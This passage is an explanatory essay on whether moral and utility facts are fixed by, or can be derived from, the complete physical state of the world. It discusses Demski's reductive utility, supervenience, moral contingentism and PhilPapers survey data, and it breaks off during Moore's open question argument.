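# Can Moral Facts Be Uncertain Once All the Physical Facts Are Known?

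## What it means for utility to depend only on the physical world

Metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are about and whether any of them are true, also asks how moral facts relate to physical ones. Suppose someone knew the complete physical state of the universe, which includes everything past, present and future that physics could describe. Would she have anything left to learn about how good or bad that universe is? Philosophers disagree about whether any further facts, meaning facts that do not follow logically from the physical state, bear on value.

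The question also arises in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Decision theorists represent what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to each way things could turn out. If value depends on facts beyond the physical ones, an agent could know exactly how things will turn out physically and still not know which number to assign.

### Utility and expected utility

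People usually choose without knowing what will result. Expected utility theory is an account of how to do this rationally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives its slogan as "choose the act with the highest expected utility".

In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, "utility" means how strongly an agent wants an outcome, whether from hunger, love, terror, moral commitment or anything else. Until the early twentieth century, most writers used the word for a psychological quantity, often the degree of pleasure, and many people now use it as a synonym for welfare. In the textbook's sense, a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades may be maximising her utility, even though the choice is bad for both her pleasure and her welfare. This broad definition allows moral facts to bear on utility. If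 an agent wants to do what is right, or wants there to be less suffering whoever suffers it, then facts about rightness and suffering bear on her utility.

The textbook has a toy case of an agent with exactly two basic desires, to be free from pain and to be admired. Treat both as all-or-nothing, and there are four possible outcomes, with these utilities:

| | Admired | Not admired |
| --- | --- | --- |
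| In pain | 1 | −5 |
| Free from pain | 5 | 0 |

She can now choose between running a long race, which will certainly hurt, and staying at home, which will not. She puts the chance of admiration at 70% if she runs and 10% if she stays. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Running has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5) = −0.8, and staying has 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5, so she should stay. If her desires stayed the same but she were 95% sure that running would win her admiration, running would have an expected utility of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−5) = 0.7, and she should run.

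An outcome in this sense has to specify everything the agent cares about, but it can leave out the rest, such as the colour of her shoes. Philosophers often work with possible worlds, which are ways things could be, specified in every detail. Each of the four outcomes is then a large set of worlds that the agent considers equally good, so her utility function assigns the same number to every world in the set.

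The example assumes that every world belongs in one of the four boxes, but the worlds need not be physical. Pain is a feeling, and whether a list of particle positions is enough to put a world in the "in pain" row is a substantive question that is not settled by the arithmetic.

### Reductive utility

Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, describes a view on which the physical description is enough. He calls it reductive utility, and he sets it up in order to reject it. It has three tenets:

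1. The possible worlds are, more or less, the possible physical configurations of the universe.
2. A utility function from worlds to real numbers represents a rational agent's preferences.
3. That function is computable.

The claim about worlds assumes some basic stuff, whether quarks, vibrating strings or something else, and a set of elementary statements about it, such as where each particle is and how it moves. No elementary statement logically implies another, though one may make another more probable, and together they determine the world completely. A world is one way of marking every elementary statement true or false. Demski calls this standpoint the "view from nowhere", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. He allows some exceptions, such as facts about where an agent is, which she might not know even if she knew the whole physical layout. He still counts a view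 that adds facts of this kind as reductive.

The tenet about utility is that the utility function U assigns a single number, U(w), to each physical state w. This number can depend on things the agent never observes, but not on anything outside w. She can therefore care about what happens in a distant galaxy or after her death. Demski concludes that once the agent has considered all the information in w, she has no uncertainty left about utility, so there are no extra "moral facts" for her to be unsure of. If moral facts exist, they must be in the universe or at least derivable from facts about it.

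The input to U is a list of statements about particles. If the agent cares about beauty and consciousness, U must include a way to identify beautiful valleys and conscious animals from those statements, since the list contains neither word and nothing outside w may contribute. As Demski puts it, the function needs to contain the "beauty-detector" and the "consciousness-detector".

Suppose two people accept the same w, down to the last particle, but disagree about whether some animal in it feels pain. Under reductive utility, unless one of them has made a mistake in working out what w implies, there is no fact for them to disagree about. Their utility functions must contain different detectors, so strictly speaking the two people have different preferences. That is a strange way to describe two people who both want less pain in the world and who each think the other is wrong about the animal.

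A single person's indecision is even harder to explain if utility depends only on the physical world. A defender of reductive utility could answer that the person is unsure what her own utility function is, or that she has logical uncertainty, meaning she hasn't worked out something that already follows from what she knows. Either answer explains her hesitation without adding facts beyond the physical ones. How plausible these answers are depends on whether more reasoning or self-knowledge could, in principle, end her hesitation.

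For the computability tenet, w is encoded as an infinite string of bits, one for each elementary statement. U is computable if there is a Turing machine (a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory) that takes w and any rational margin of error ε > 0, prints a number within ε of U(w), and halts. Since the machine halts, it reads only finitely many bits, so the bits it has not read cannot move the utility more than ε away from the number it printed. The usual argument for computability is that an agent has to use its utility function, and it is hard to see how it could use a function it cannot evaluate. Demski does not find this convincing, and his own proposal attaches preferences to propositions instead of to whole worlds.

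Demski warns that he may be attacking a straw man. He does not recall seeing anyone lay out and defend the view except in conversation, though he expects that many people assume a good part of it. One reader of the post reported that he had held the view until he read it, while another said that he certainly did not evaluate his utility on quarks. Demski also told readers that he had included computability with the other tenets because he wanted to make several points at once. A person could accept some of the tenets without the others, for example by thinking that physics settles all value while doubting that any machine could calculate it.

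The claims about worlds and utility are roughly what results from combining expected utility theory with physicalism, the view that everything is physical. If only the physical exists, it is natural to conclude that there is nothing else to care about or be uncertain of.

### Three senses in which physics could fix value

The claim that the physical state fixes value can mean at least three things. It can mean that the physical state necessitates the value: all possible worlds with the same physical state have the same value, whether or not anyone can tell what it is. Philosophers call this the supervenience of value on the physical. It can also mean that the value is derivable, meaning that someone with a complete physical description could work it out by reasoning alone, given unlimited time and cleverness. Or it can mean that the value is computable, meaning that a Turing machine could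 calculate it, exactly or as closely as one likes, in finitely many steps.

A physical state can necessitate a fact that can't be deduced from a description of that state in the vocabulary of physics alone. Suppose a physicist has a complete description of a kitchen in that vocabulary, and according to it H2O molecules are falling from the tap. If water just is H2O, then every possible kitchen in that physical state has a tap that drips water, so the physical state necessitates that water is dripping. But the word "water" is not in the vocabulary of physics. If the physicist has never learned that H2O is the stuff people call "water", she can't deduce from her description that water is dripping, even though she isn't missing any fact about the kitchen.

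One could object that the example describes only the kitchen. A description of the whole universe would include every speaker who ever used the word, and philosophers disagree about whether the missing link could then be derived too. The example does at least show that necessitation and derivability are different relations, and that inferring one from the other requires an argument.

Now tell the physicist what water is, and let her ask whether the tap will ever drip again. Imagine that the kitchen lasts for ever and that the record covers every day of it. If the tap has stopped for good, this follows from the record: no drip tomorrow, none the day after, and so on through all the days there are. A reasoner who could take in the entire record at once would have her answer. A machine that reads the record day by day never gets there, because after any number of dry days the next one may be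 wet, and so it can never print "no more drips" and halt. The fact is derivable and not computable. (This does rely on an ideal reasoner who can use infinitely many premises. Someone who insists that every derivation be finite will say that the fact is not derivable either.)

Demski gives an example with the same structure. An agent gets 10 units of utility if it pushes a button on any day, and −10 if it never does. The complete history of the world determines which it gets, but no machine can confirm the −10 by reading that history.

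The tenet that utility is a function of worlds requires only that the physical state necessitate the utility, so that identical states always have the same utility. The further claim that an agent who knows the world w completely has no uncertainty left about its utility requires more. Mathematicians can define functions whose values nobody is able to find, and an agent with such a utility function could know w completely and still not know how good it is. This gap is easy to miss in textbook probability theory, which assumes that the agent already knows every logical consequence of her beliefs. The assumption is harmless when the utility can be derived from the physical state. But if the state necessitates the utility and no reasoning leads from one to the other, even a perfect logician could remain unsure.

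Denying that there are extra moral facts could mean that two physically identical worlds never differ morally, or, more strongly, that a perfect reasoner given a world's physical description would have no moral questions left.

### A creature in a marsh

A planner has to decide whether to clear a marsh where an unfamiliar creature lives. She has the complete physical record of the creature, and for each option she knows the entire physical state of the universe that would follow. She therefore knows what every cell in the creature does, and whether the creature would pull away from the diggers or guard a wound afterwards. Clearing the marsh would bring some benefit, but she wants to avoid causing suffering, and she does not know whether the creature has phenomenal consciousness, that is, whether there is anything it is like to be that creature.

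Her ignorance could have several sources. The physical state may not necessitate an answer, in which case a world physically identical to hers could contain a creature that feels nothing. It may necessitate an answer that no one could reach by reasoning from the record. Or the answer may be derivable, but she has not finished the derivation, either because she is slow or because no finite procedure completes it. She would hesitate in much the same way in each case, but further thought about the record alone could be sure to help a good enough reasoner only if the answer is derivable.

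Even if she somehow learned that the creature does feel pain, she could still wonder how much its pain matters compared with a dog's, or with the benefit of clearing the marsh. She could ask again whether anything in the physical record settles the question.

### What philosophers think

Philosophers disagree about whether even familiar animals are conscious. For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 professional philosophers, of whom 1,785 completed the survey. Of those who answered the question about other minds, 65% accepted or leaned toward the view that some fish are conscious. For flies, 35% did, and 38% were against. Some of this disagreement is presumably ordinary ignorance, since nobody has the complete physical record of a fly.

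Other questions bear more directly on further facts. The survey's figures combine those who accept a view with those who lean toward it:

| Topic | Position | Share | Main alternatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaethics | Moral realism | 62.1% | Anti-realism 26.1% |
| Nature of morality | Non-naturalism | 26.6% | Naturalist realism 31.6% |
| Mind | Physicalism | 51.9% | Non-physicalism 32.1% |
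| Zombies | Metaphysically possible | 24.4% | Conceivable but not possible 36.5%; inconceivable 16.4% |
| Aesthetic value | Objective | 43.5% | Subjective 40.6% |

Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks of them. Naturalist realists think these are natural facts, the kind the sciences study, and non-naturalists deny this. In this debate, zombies are imaginary beings that are physically identical to conscious ones but have no experience. On a related survey question, 20.7% of respondents favoured non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes such as approval rather than describe facts.

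Only about 1,000 people answered the question about the nature of morality, because it went to a random sixth of the respondents and to those who volunteered for extra questions. The sample consists of philosophers in English-speaking countries and others who publish in English. The near tie on aesthetic value also depends on who is counted. Within the group of departments that Bourget and Chalmers could compare with their 2009 survey, the leading answer changed from objective to subjective. The 2020 survey seems to be the latest, since PhilPapers, the online index of philosophy behind the surveys, lists it as the most recent, though on an undated page. Bourget and Chalmers decline to treat the results as a guide to the truth, since it is unclear whether philosophers' opinions tend to converge on it.

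The survey can show which combinations of views have supporters. Among the 1,785 respondents, 1,067 favoured moral realism and 900 favoured physicalism about the mind, so at least 182 must have favoured both. These respondents still have to say how the moral facts they believe in relate to the physical ones. Realism alone does not answer that, and neither does non-naturalism, because a non-naturalist can agree that the natural facts necessitate the moral ones.

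The answers about zombies roughly correspond to the distinction between necessitation and derivability. The 24.4% who think zombies are possible deny that the physical state necessitates consciousness. The largest group, at 36.5%, think zombies are conceivable but impossible. A natural reading is that they think the physical state necessitates consciousness but that reasoning alone can't derive consciousness from it, though some would dispute the step from conceivability to the second claim. If this group is right, the physical facts in the planner's record necessitate an answer to whether the creature in the marsh feels anything, but she may still be unable to work out that answer from the record.

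## Could two physically identical worlds differ morally?

Suppose the planner learns exactly what the creature in the marsh feels. She may still wonder whether clearing the marsh would be wrong. Could it be wrong in her world but permissible in a physically identical one? Most philosophers think that moral facts supervene on other facts, meaning that they cannot vary unless those other facts do. They disagree about which facts these are, and the physical facts are only one candidate.

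The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* introduces the idea with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. If another act matched his in the amount taken, the method, how much the customers trusted him, what the money was spent on, and all the consequences, it seems that act could not be right.

### Weak, strong and global supervenience

Let the "base" properties be whatever properties the moral ones supervene on. Weak supervenience is a claim about what happens inside each possible world. If the manager's act is wrong, then it has some base property, perhaps a very complicated one, such that every act in the same world with that property is also wrong. Strong supervenience extends this across worlds, so that every act with that property in any possible world is wrong. In symbols, with F for a moral property, G for a base property and □ for "necessarily":

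- Weak: □∀x[Fx → ∃G(Gx ∧ ∀y(Gy → Fy))]
- Strong: □∀x[Fx → ∃G(Gx ∧ □∀y(Gy → Fy))]

The formulas differ only in the second □. To see its effect, suppose instead that the manager gives the money to a hospital, and that nothing else he could have done would have produced more happiness. Suppose also that two worlds, A and B, have all the same base facts, and that each contains two embezzlements of exactly this kind. In A, an act is right if and only if it maximises happiness, so both embezzlements are right. In B, betraying someone's trust is always wrong, so both are wrong.

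Weak supervenience holds here, because neither world contains two acts that share all their base properties but differ morally. Strong supervenience fails, because an act in A and an act in B share all their base properties but differ morally. Unlike strong supervenience, weak supervenience therefore allows basic moral principles to vary between worlds with nothing else to explain the variation.

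Global supervenience compares whole worlds instead of single acts or people. It holds that two worlds with the same distribution of base properties also have the same distribution of moral properties. A and B violate this too. Philosophers generally agree that strong supervenience entails both weak and global supervenience, but they dispute whether global supervenience entails strong.

Global supervenience bears most directly on utility, since a utility function takes whole worlds as inputs. If worlds A and B have the same physical state w but A is better, no function of w can assign the right utility to both.

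### The case for strong supervenience

McPherson (2011), in *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, argues for supervenience starting from particular cases. It seems impossible for a world to be just like this one except that its Rwandan genocide was a wonderful thing. The same goes for everyday matters such as promising, so the impossibility does not seem to depend on anything peculiar to genocide. Each case gives one necessary connection between a moral property and other properties. McPherson then points out that a single general thesis would account for all of these connections, which is better than a long list of separate necessities.

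The cases support strong supervenience because they compare what is actual with what is merely possible. In R. M. Hare's classic example, if St Francis was a good person, then anyone exactly like him in all other ways would have to be good too. Väyrynen (2016), in *The Supervenience Challenge to Non-Naturalism*, sees no reason why it should matter whether the duplicate really exists.

The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick gives a further reason. He thought that we have to accept some arbitrariness in physics, but not in right and wrong. The universe started in one condition and not another, and there may be no explanation for that. If maximising happiness were right in A and not in B, and nothing else distinguished the two worlds, the moral difference would also be unexplained, which Sidgwick rules out.

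According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common view is that supervenience is a conceptual truth, one that holds because of what moral words mean. If someone insisted, even under questioning, that one of two exactly similar acts was right and the other wrong, we might suspect her of misusing the words. But the meaning of "wrong" can hardly settle which base properties make an act wrong, since utilitarians and Kantians both understand the word.

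A more careful version is that the meaning guarantees only that some such base property exists and that it goes with wrongness as a matter of metaphysical necessity. Something is metaphysically necessary if it holds in every possible world, whatever that world's laws of nature. The usual example is that gold atoms have 79 protons. Scientists had to discover this, but a substance whose atoms had some other number of protons would not be gold.

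Alison Hills, a moral philosopher, doubts that the genocide case is good evidence. Perhaps people fail to imagine a wonderful genocide only because they find the exercise distasteful. The difficulty goes away when less is at stake, since most people can conceive of a well-meant lie either as permissible or as impermissible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers Hills's example by comparing it to the case of someone who can't remember the atomic number of plutonium. She can entertain several numbers, but she does not think that two possible plutonium atoms could differ in how many protons they have. Likewise, someone who can entertain either verdict on the lie may not know which is correct. It is much harder to conceive that both verdicts are possible for exactly the same lie in the same circumstances. This reply seems right, though it shows only that the example is compatible with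 strong supervenience.

### What the moral facts depend on

The bank manager's case suggests that there is no moral difference without some non-moral difference, but it doesn't follow that this difference must be *physical*. Even the common claim that the moral supervenes on the natural is open to counterexamples. James Klagge pointed out that two worlds might be alike in all natural respects but differ in what supernatural beings do to one another, and that this could matter morally. Nicholas Sturgeon accepts that the moral supervenes on the natural, but says this is because he is a moral naturalist. A theist who thinks that God's wishes matter morally has no reason to agree with him.

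The claim that the moral supervenes on the non-moral is also harder to defend than it looks. Suppose that goodness is the same thing as pleasantness, as some philosophers have thought, and that two worlds could differ only in how much pleasantness they contain. Pleasantness would then be a moral property, so the two worlds would differ morally without differing in any non-moral way. The claim that the moral supervenes on all properties, moral ones included, avoids this problem but is trivial, because any moral difference is already a difference in those properties.

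McPherson avoids this problem by defining the base in terms of what non-naturalists believe. They hold that moral properties are *sui generis*, meaning they are a kind of their own, neither reducible to other properties nor continuous with them. A base property is then any property that is not a *sui generis* moral property and does not have one in its definition. If naturalism is true, moral properties are in the base and supervene on it trivially. If God's wishes matter, they are in the base too. McPherson thinks every moral realist should be able to accept supervenience on such a base.

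Nearly everyone can accept the thesis because the base is so broad. To conclude that moral facts supervene on the physical state, one must also assume that everything morally relevant in the base does. (Supervenience is transitive, so the two claims together would be enough.) Anyone who thinks zombies are possible will reject this assumption. If the creature in the marsh suffers in one world and feels nothing in a physically identical one, draining the marsh may be wrong only in the first. Strong supervenience on the base would still hold, because the creature's pain is itself a difference in the base, but w would not fix what is right.

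There is also a smaller gap, because a complete physical description does not rule out nonphysical things. It is true of a purely physical world, and also of a world with the same physical things plus a suffering ghost who never affects them. To exclude the ghost, one has to add "and that is all there is". An agent who is certain that there are no ghosts can ignore worlds with ghosts, but her certainty does not come from the physical description.

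### Explaining the connection

Supervenience is only a pattern in which moral properties never vary unless the base properties also vary. Simon Blackburn used the question of why this pattern holds to argue against moral realism in general. He started from two claims. It is a conceptual truth that acts with all the same natural properties have the same moral properties, yet no natural description of an act conceptually entails a moral one.

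Given a complete natural description of an act, the second claim lets us coherently suppose that all acts fitting it are wrong, or that none are. The first claim rules out supposing that some are wrong and others are not. Blackburn calls this the ban on mixed worlds, and he thinks realists can't explain it. He was a non-cognitivist at the time, and his own explanation was that moral attitudes are supposed to guide decisions, which they would do poorly if they treated exactly similar cases differently.

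A moral naturalist has a fairly easy answer. If our concept of a moral property is the concept of some natural property or other, then naturally identical acts must be morally identical, even if the concept does not tell us which natural property it is. This answer is not available to non-naturalists, and McPherson directs his own version of the challenge at them alone. It has three premises:

1. No two possible worlds are alike in all base respects and different in moral respects.
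2. If non-naturalism is true, this is a brute necessity, that is, an unexplained one, and it connects properties of separate kinds.
3. A theory becomes significantly less plausible if it includes brute necessities of this sort.

The third premise draws on the idea that if two properties are separate, we expect to be able to find either without the other. When we can't, there is usually an explanation. For example, nothing can be scarlet without being red, which makes sense if being red just is being scarlet, crimson or some other such shade. McPherson does not claim that the premises refute non-naturalism, whose other merits might outweigh this problem.

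The second premise looks like the weakest, so non-naturalists have mostly tried to explain supervenience. One idea is that it needs no explanation beyond the meaning of moral words. Väyrynen compares this to saying that magnets attract iron because of what "magnet" means. Even if attracting iron were part of the word's meaning, we would still want to know how magnets do it.

Other explanations appeal to essences. The essence of a thing is what it is to be that thing. A philosopher who thinks that all necessities come from essences will look for an essence that connects moral facts to natural facts. But protons and badness don't seem to figure in each other's essences.

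Stephanie Leary suggests that some properties lie between the physical and the moral. On her view, it is part of the essence of pain that a creature is in pain if certain nerve fibres fire, and also that painful experiences are bad. The essence of pain would then connect the nerve fibres to the badness, even though badness is not defined in terms of nerves.

Anandi Hattiangadi, who thinks non-naturalists should give up strong supervenience, objects that Leary's proposal is not a form of non-naturalism. If the existence of pain guarantees the existence of badness, badness does not seem to be a separate kind of thing. Whether this objection succeeds depends on how separate a non-naturalist needs badness to be. Väyrynen defines non-naturalism as denying that moral properties have a tight explanation *wholly* in natural or supernatural terms. Pain, as Leary describes it, is partly a moral property,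 so her proposal seems to satisfy that definition. Her proposal is less help to someone who doubts that the physical state fixes experience, because such a person will deny that firing nerve fibres guarantee pain.

A different approach brings in moral principles. In *The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations* (2019), Fogal and Risberg argue that a natural fact, such as that Joyce lied, and a moral principle, such as that lying is wrong, together explain why a particular act was wrong. They observe that it would be strange to say that Joyce acted wrongly because she lied but that there is nothing wrong with lying. Their opponent Selim Berker thinks that the lie alone explains the wrongness, and that the principle only summarises many such explanations.

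If Fogal and Risberg are right and the principles hold in every possible world, strong supervenience follows. Any possible duplicate of Joyce's act would also be a lie, and the same principle would apply to it, so it would be wrong too. The principles themselves do not need to depend on natural facts, because strong supervenience concerns only the properties of particular acts and people.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has a similar account, which also has to explain why the principles would hold in every possible world. He separates the contingent fact that a piece of metal has a sharp edge from the "pure" normative truth that *if* it had one, that would be a reason not to press one's hand against it. He holds that all pure normative truths are necessary.

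Väyrynen, following Mark Schroeder, replies that these truths are themselves unexplained necessary relations between distinct things. Scanlon can't explain why this fact favours this action, or why it must. Explaining many necessities by a few principles is progress by McPherson's own standard of unification, but it leaves some necessities unexplained. One way to avoid those is to keep the principles and deny that they are necessary.

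### Could the moral principles have been different?

Moral contingentism is the view that basic moral principles could have been different while everything non-moral stayed the same. In *Against Moral Contingentism*, Väyrynen (2021) distinguishes this view from the undisputed point that some moral principles depend on contingent non-moral facts. For example, kicking dogs for fun is wrong, but it would not be if dogs had shells like armadillos and didn't mind. Contingentists claim that even "pure" moral laws, which are not supposed to depend on any such facts, could have been different, such as the principle that one ought to maximise happiness.

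Contingentists do not think that moral laws are accidents. Kit Fine proposed that these laws have their own kind of necessity, normative necessity, which does not reduce to metaphysical necessity. On Gideon Rosen's account, a moral law is normatively necessary if it is true and would still have been true whatever the non-normative facts had been. If torture is wrong, it would still have been wrong if everyone had approved of it, or if the laws of nature had been different. On this view, there are possible worlds where torture is not wrong, but no change to the non-moral facts about our world would have made it one of them.

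Many philosophers hold that the law of gravity could have been false, but they keep it fixed when they ask what would have happened if someone had dropped a glass. A contingentist can similarly keep the basic moral principles fixed when she asks whether a duplicate of St Francis would have been good, and so she can agree that he would. She can even accept a restricted form of strong supervenience, on which there is no moral difference without a base difference among worlds with the same basic moral principles. But she has to give up Sidgwick's ban on arbitrary variation.

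Väyrynen sets out Rosen's argument for contingentism, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Something is metaphysically possible if and only if it is logically consistent with the essences of all things.
2. If strong supervenience is true, then rightness is necessarily equivalent to some natural condition Φ. (At the least, Φ could be an enormous list of every complete natural description that a right act could have.)
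3. So if strong supervenience is true, the equivalence between rightness and Φ follows from the essence of something.
4. If non-naturalism is true, it does not follow from the essence of anything.
5. So if non-naturalism is true, strong supervenience is false.

The point about protons and badness supports the fourth premise. Someone could know everything about the essences of rightness and the natural properties in Φ and still not know that the two go together. Väyrynen illustrates the result with an example adapted from Rosen. Reading a philosophy paper is presumably permissible in our world. In a world with exactly the same non-moral facts where act-utilitarianism is true, reading it is wrong because the reader could have done more good by licking stamps for Oxfam. Rosen thinks that nothing in the essences of things makes that world impossible.

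The first premise is a substantial theory about necessity, on which there are fewer necessities than many philosophers accept. Someone more confident of strong supervenience than of this theory can keep supervenience and reject the theory. The second premise assumes that the base is natural, which a theist would dispute, though Rosen could presumably add supernatural conditions to Φ. Leary's account of pain directly challenges the fourth premise. Väyrynen also objects to how Rosen distinguishes naturalism from non-naturalism. Rosen treats having a necessary equivalent in non-moral terms as the mark of a natural property, but a moral property could be natural in its own right and have no such equivalent.

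Hattiangadi's argument does not rely on essences. Let N be a statement of all the natural facts, plus the claim that nothing exists beyond what they require, and let M be some moral truth.

1. It is conceivable that N is true and M is false. A perfect reasoner could fill in every detail without finding any contradiction, or any conflict with what reasoning alone can establish.
2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
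3. So there is a possible world with all the same natural facts where M is false, and strong supervenience is false.

N contains much more than w, because Hattiangadi counts psychological facts, including facts about who suffers, as natural. If her argument works, adding all the experiences in the universe to the physical description would still not determine what is right.

Hattiangadi supports the first premise with examples of moral disagreement. Suppose it is right to kill one person to save five. People who deny this are mistaken, but they are not contradicting themselves or misusing the word "right". Now imagine a community who use words much as we do, except that they call painful things good. We seem to disagree with them about what is good. If "pain is bad" were part of the meaning of our moral words, they would instead mean something else by "good". Hattiangadi concludes that no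 such principle is true by definition.

She still has to show that a perfect reasoner couldn't get from N to M in some other way. She considers several close ties between the natural and the moral that might allow this, and argues that each is incompatible with non-naturalism. But her argument may have a gap, because many philosophers think that we know basic moral principles by reflection alone. Perhaps a perfect reasoner could know them this way even if nothing about the essences of things explained why the principles were true. If so, the reasoner would find a conflict between N and the falsity of M, and the first premise would be false.

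The second premise needs care, because some conceivable things are impossible. Before people discovered that water is H2O, they could coherently suppose it was something else. Hattiangadi answers that moral words do not work like "water". If the stuff in rivers had turned out to have a different composition, "water" would have referred to that different stuff. But if non-naturalism is true, "good" refers to the same property however the natural facts turn out. So when we conceive of a world where M is false, we can't be mistaking some other property for goodness.

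The more serious objection is that the basic principles might be necessary. We can conceive of God existing and of God not existing, but if God exists necessarily, his non-existence is impossible. Whichever moral theory is false may also be impossible, even though we can conceive of it being true, just as the forgetful person's wrong guesses about plutonium are impossible.

Hattiangadi replies that non-naturalists cannot explain why the principles would be necessary. Non-naturalists who are willing to accept an unexplained necessity need not answer this objection. Hattiangadi accepts that on her own view nothing explains why a given principle holds in one world and not in another, so the disagreement is largely over which of the two is worse to leave unexplained.

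Both arguments assume non-naturalism. A moral naturalist can accept every inference in them and still keep strong supervenience. Someone undecided could treat contingentism as a reason to reject non-naturalism. McPherson considers non-naturalism without supervenience much less plausible than non-naturalism, and Fogal and Risberg also consider giving up strong supervenience a disadvantage.

### Authority and luck

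Väyrynen argues that contingentism makes it hard to see why anyone should obey the moral law. He imagines Wayne, a counterpart in another possible world who is exactly like him in every non-moral way. Pushing someone in front of a runaway trolley to save five others is wrong in Väyrynen's world but right in Wayne's. Morality is supposed to have an authority that club rules lack. If it does, something has to explain why one law has authority over Väyrynen and a different one over Wayne.

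The explanation can't be a non-moral difference between them, because there isn't one. It also can't be that the arguments for utilitarianism are better in Wayne's world, because those arguments concern things like the difference between killing and letting die and are equally persuasive wherever someone gives them. The only remaining explanation is that the two men live in different worlds, which Väyrynen thinks matters no more than whether a killing takes place on a Tuesday or a Thursday.

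Hattiangadi compares moral laws to laws of nature. If the laws of nature are contingent, there may be no deep explanation of why they hold here and not elsewhere, and few people find this troubling. Väyrynen grants the point about laws of nature but says his question is about justification. People have to decide which moral principles to follow, but not which laws of nature to follow.

The strength of this objection depends on whether a basic moral law could be true and still lack authority. Väyrynen thinks we should distinguish a law's truth from its authority, since critics such as Nietzsche could accept that morality requires certain things but deny that its requirements have any authority over us. A contingentist could answer that if an act is wrong in the non-naturalist's sense, its wrongness is enough to give people a reason to avoid it. Väyrynen would say that this assumes what the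 contingentist has to prove. But he agrees that even a necessary basic law may have no deeper explanation, so the complaint specific to contingentism is that the laws differ between people who are alike in every other way.

A related worry is that contingentism makes it a coincidence that any of our moral beliefs are true. Parents try to raise their children with love, and they believe this is good. In a world with the same non-moral facts but different moral principles, they would act the same way and believe the same thing, but what they did might be monstrous. Väyrynen, who credits this argument to James Dreier, finds it very hard to believe that our moral beliefs are true merely by luck.

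In a note in *Against Moral Contingentism*, Väyrynen reports Rosen's answer that worlds with different moral principles are more remote from ours than any world that differs only in non-moral ways. Our moral beliefs could therefore be reliable across all the circumstances we might easily have been in. Väyrynen accepts that contingentism may have no special problem about moral knowledge.

Rosen's answer explains why true moral beliefs would not easily have been false, but not how we came to have true ones. Someone who thinks that the principles are necessary also has to explain that. If evolution and upbringing would have given us the same beliefs whatever the moral truth was, it is surprising that they gave us the correct ones, and it is no less surprising if the truth could not have been otherwise.

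### Two gods who know everything about their world

Even a complete third-person description leaves some nonmoral facts unsettled. The philosopher David Lewis imagined two gods who live in the same world and know every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both gods know this, but neither knows which of the two he is.

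Describing the world further won't help, because both gods already know that the god on the tallest mountain throws manna, but neither knows whether he is that god. Suppose that life provides 10 units of comfort on the tallest mountain and 2 on the coldest. A god who cares only about his own comfort doesn't know whether his utility is 10 or 2, even though he knows the world w completely. His utility is a function of the pair (w, i), where i is his position in the world.

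Demski allows an exception for facts like this in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, with good reason, since a description of the world from no particular point of view doesn't specify which part of it an agent is. The exception weakens the reductive view very little. w already includes both positions the god might occupy and how comfortable each one is. The god needs only a pointer to one of them, which doesn't add a new kind of thing to the universe.

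Contingentism makes moral facts look somewhat like facts about one's own location. Väyrynen describes it as making a person's obligations depend on her location in the space of possible worlds, so ignorance of the moral law would be a kind of ignorance about where one is. But this differs from the ignorance of Lewis's gods, who know which world they are in but not their place within it. An agent who is unsure of the moral law already knows her place, but may not know which of several physically identical worlds is hers. Hattiangadi includes a marker for a person, a place and a time in her starting description, and argues that the moral truths still do not follow.

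The two kinds of fact also matter to different agents. A god who cares equally about both gods' comfort does not need to know which god he is, because he can add 10 and 2 and get 12 either way. He would still need to know the moral facts if he wanted to do what is right. Also, although w contains a complete list of the positions he might occupy, it does not list the moral principles that might be true.

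So a defender of reductive utility can accept facts about who and where one is and still reject further moral facts, but not on the ground that a complete third-person description must leave nothing to be uncertain about.

### Writing utility as a function of w

Take an agent who wants the world to be as good as possible. What her utility is a function of depends on which view is correct:

| View | Inputs to her utility function |
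| --- | --- |
| All moral facts supervene on the physical state | w |
| Moral principles are necessary, but physics does not fix everything in the base | w, plus facts about experiences or supernatural beings |
| Moral principles are contingent | w, plus the moral principles, and any base facts that physics does not fix |

A moral naturalist who thinks that the physical fixes everything natural can write U(w). So can a non-naturalist who thinks that the moral principles are necessary and that physics fixes the rest of the base. On either view, an agent who knows w may still not know which function U is. She may be unsure whether it is U₁, which ranks worlds as a utilitarian would, or U₂, which ranks them as a Kantian would.

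A contingentist would say that the same agent has a single function U(w, m), where m stands for the moral principles, and is unsure about m. If m₁ is utilitarianism and m₂ is the Kantian principle, then U(w, m₁) = U₁(w) and U(w, m₂) = U₂(w). The numbers are the same on both descriptions, so the agent could make the same choices if the probabilities of the two principles were also the same on both.

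The two descriptions differ over what she is uncertain about. If the principles are contingent, she does not know which possible world she is in. Expected utility theory handles that uncertainty in the ordinary way if its worlds include moral facts as well as physical ones. If the principles are necessary, one of her two candidate principles is false in every possible world. A theory that assigns probabilities only to sets of possible worlds has to give that principle a probability of zero, even though she can't rule it out. To represent her uncertainty, the theory would also need to include impossible scenarios. Whether she could rule those scenarios out just by thinking harder depends on whether the moral truths can be derived from what she already knows.

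## Could someone know every physical fact and still not know what is right?

We assume from here on that the physical state w necessitates every moral fact, so two physically identical worlds never differ morally. The planner still has to find out what those moral facts are. If she knew w completely and reasoned perfectly, could she work out whether clearing the marsh would be wrong?

### The open question argument

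G. E. Moore gave the best-known reason for thinking that someone could know every physical fact and still not know what is right. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he considers the proposal that "good" means "what we desire to desire". If it did, asking whether it is good to desire to desire something would be asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it. Moore observes that the question about goodness is easy to understand, and that nobody who asks it has anything so complicated in mind. He expects every other definition to fail in the same way. For example, someone who asks whether pleasure is good is not merely asking whether pleasure is pleasant.

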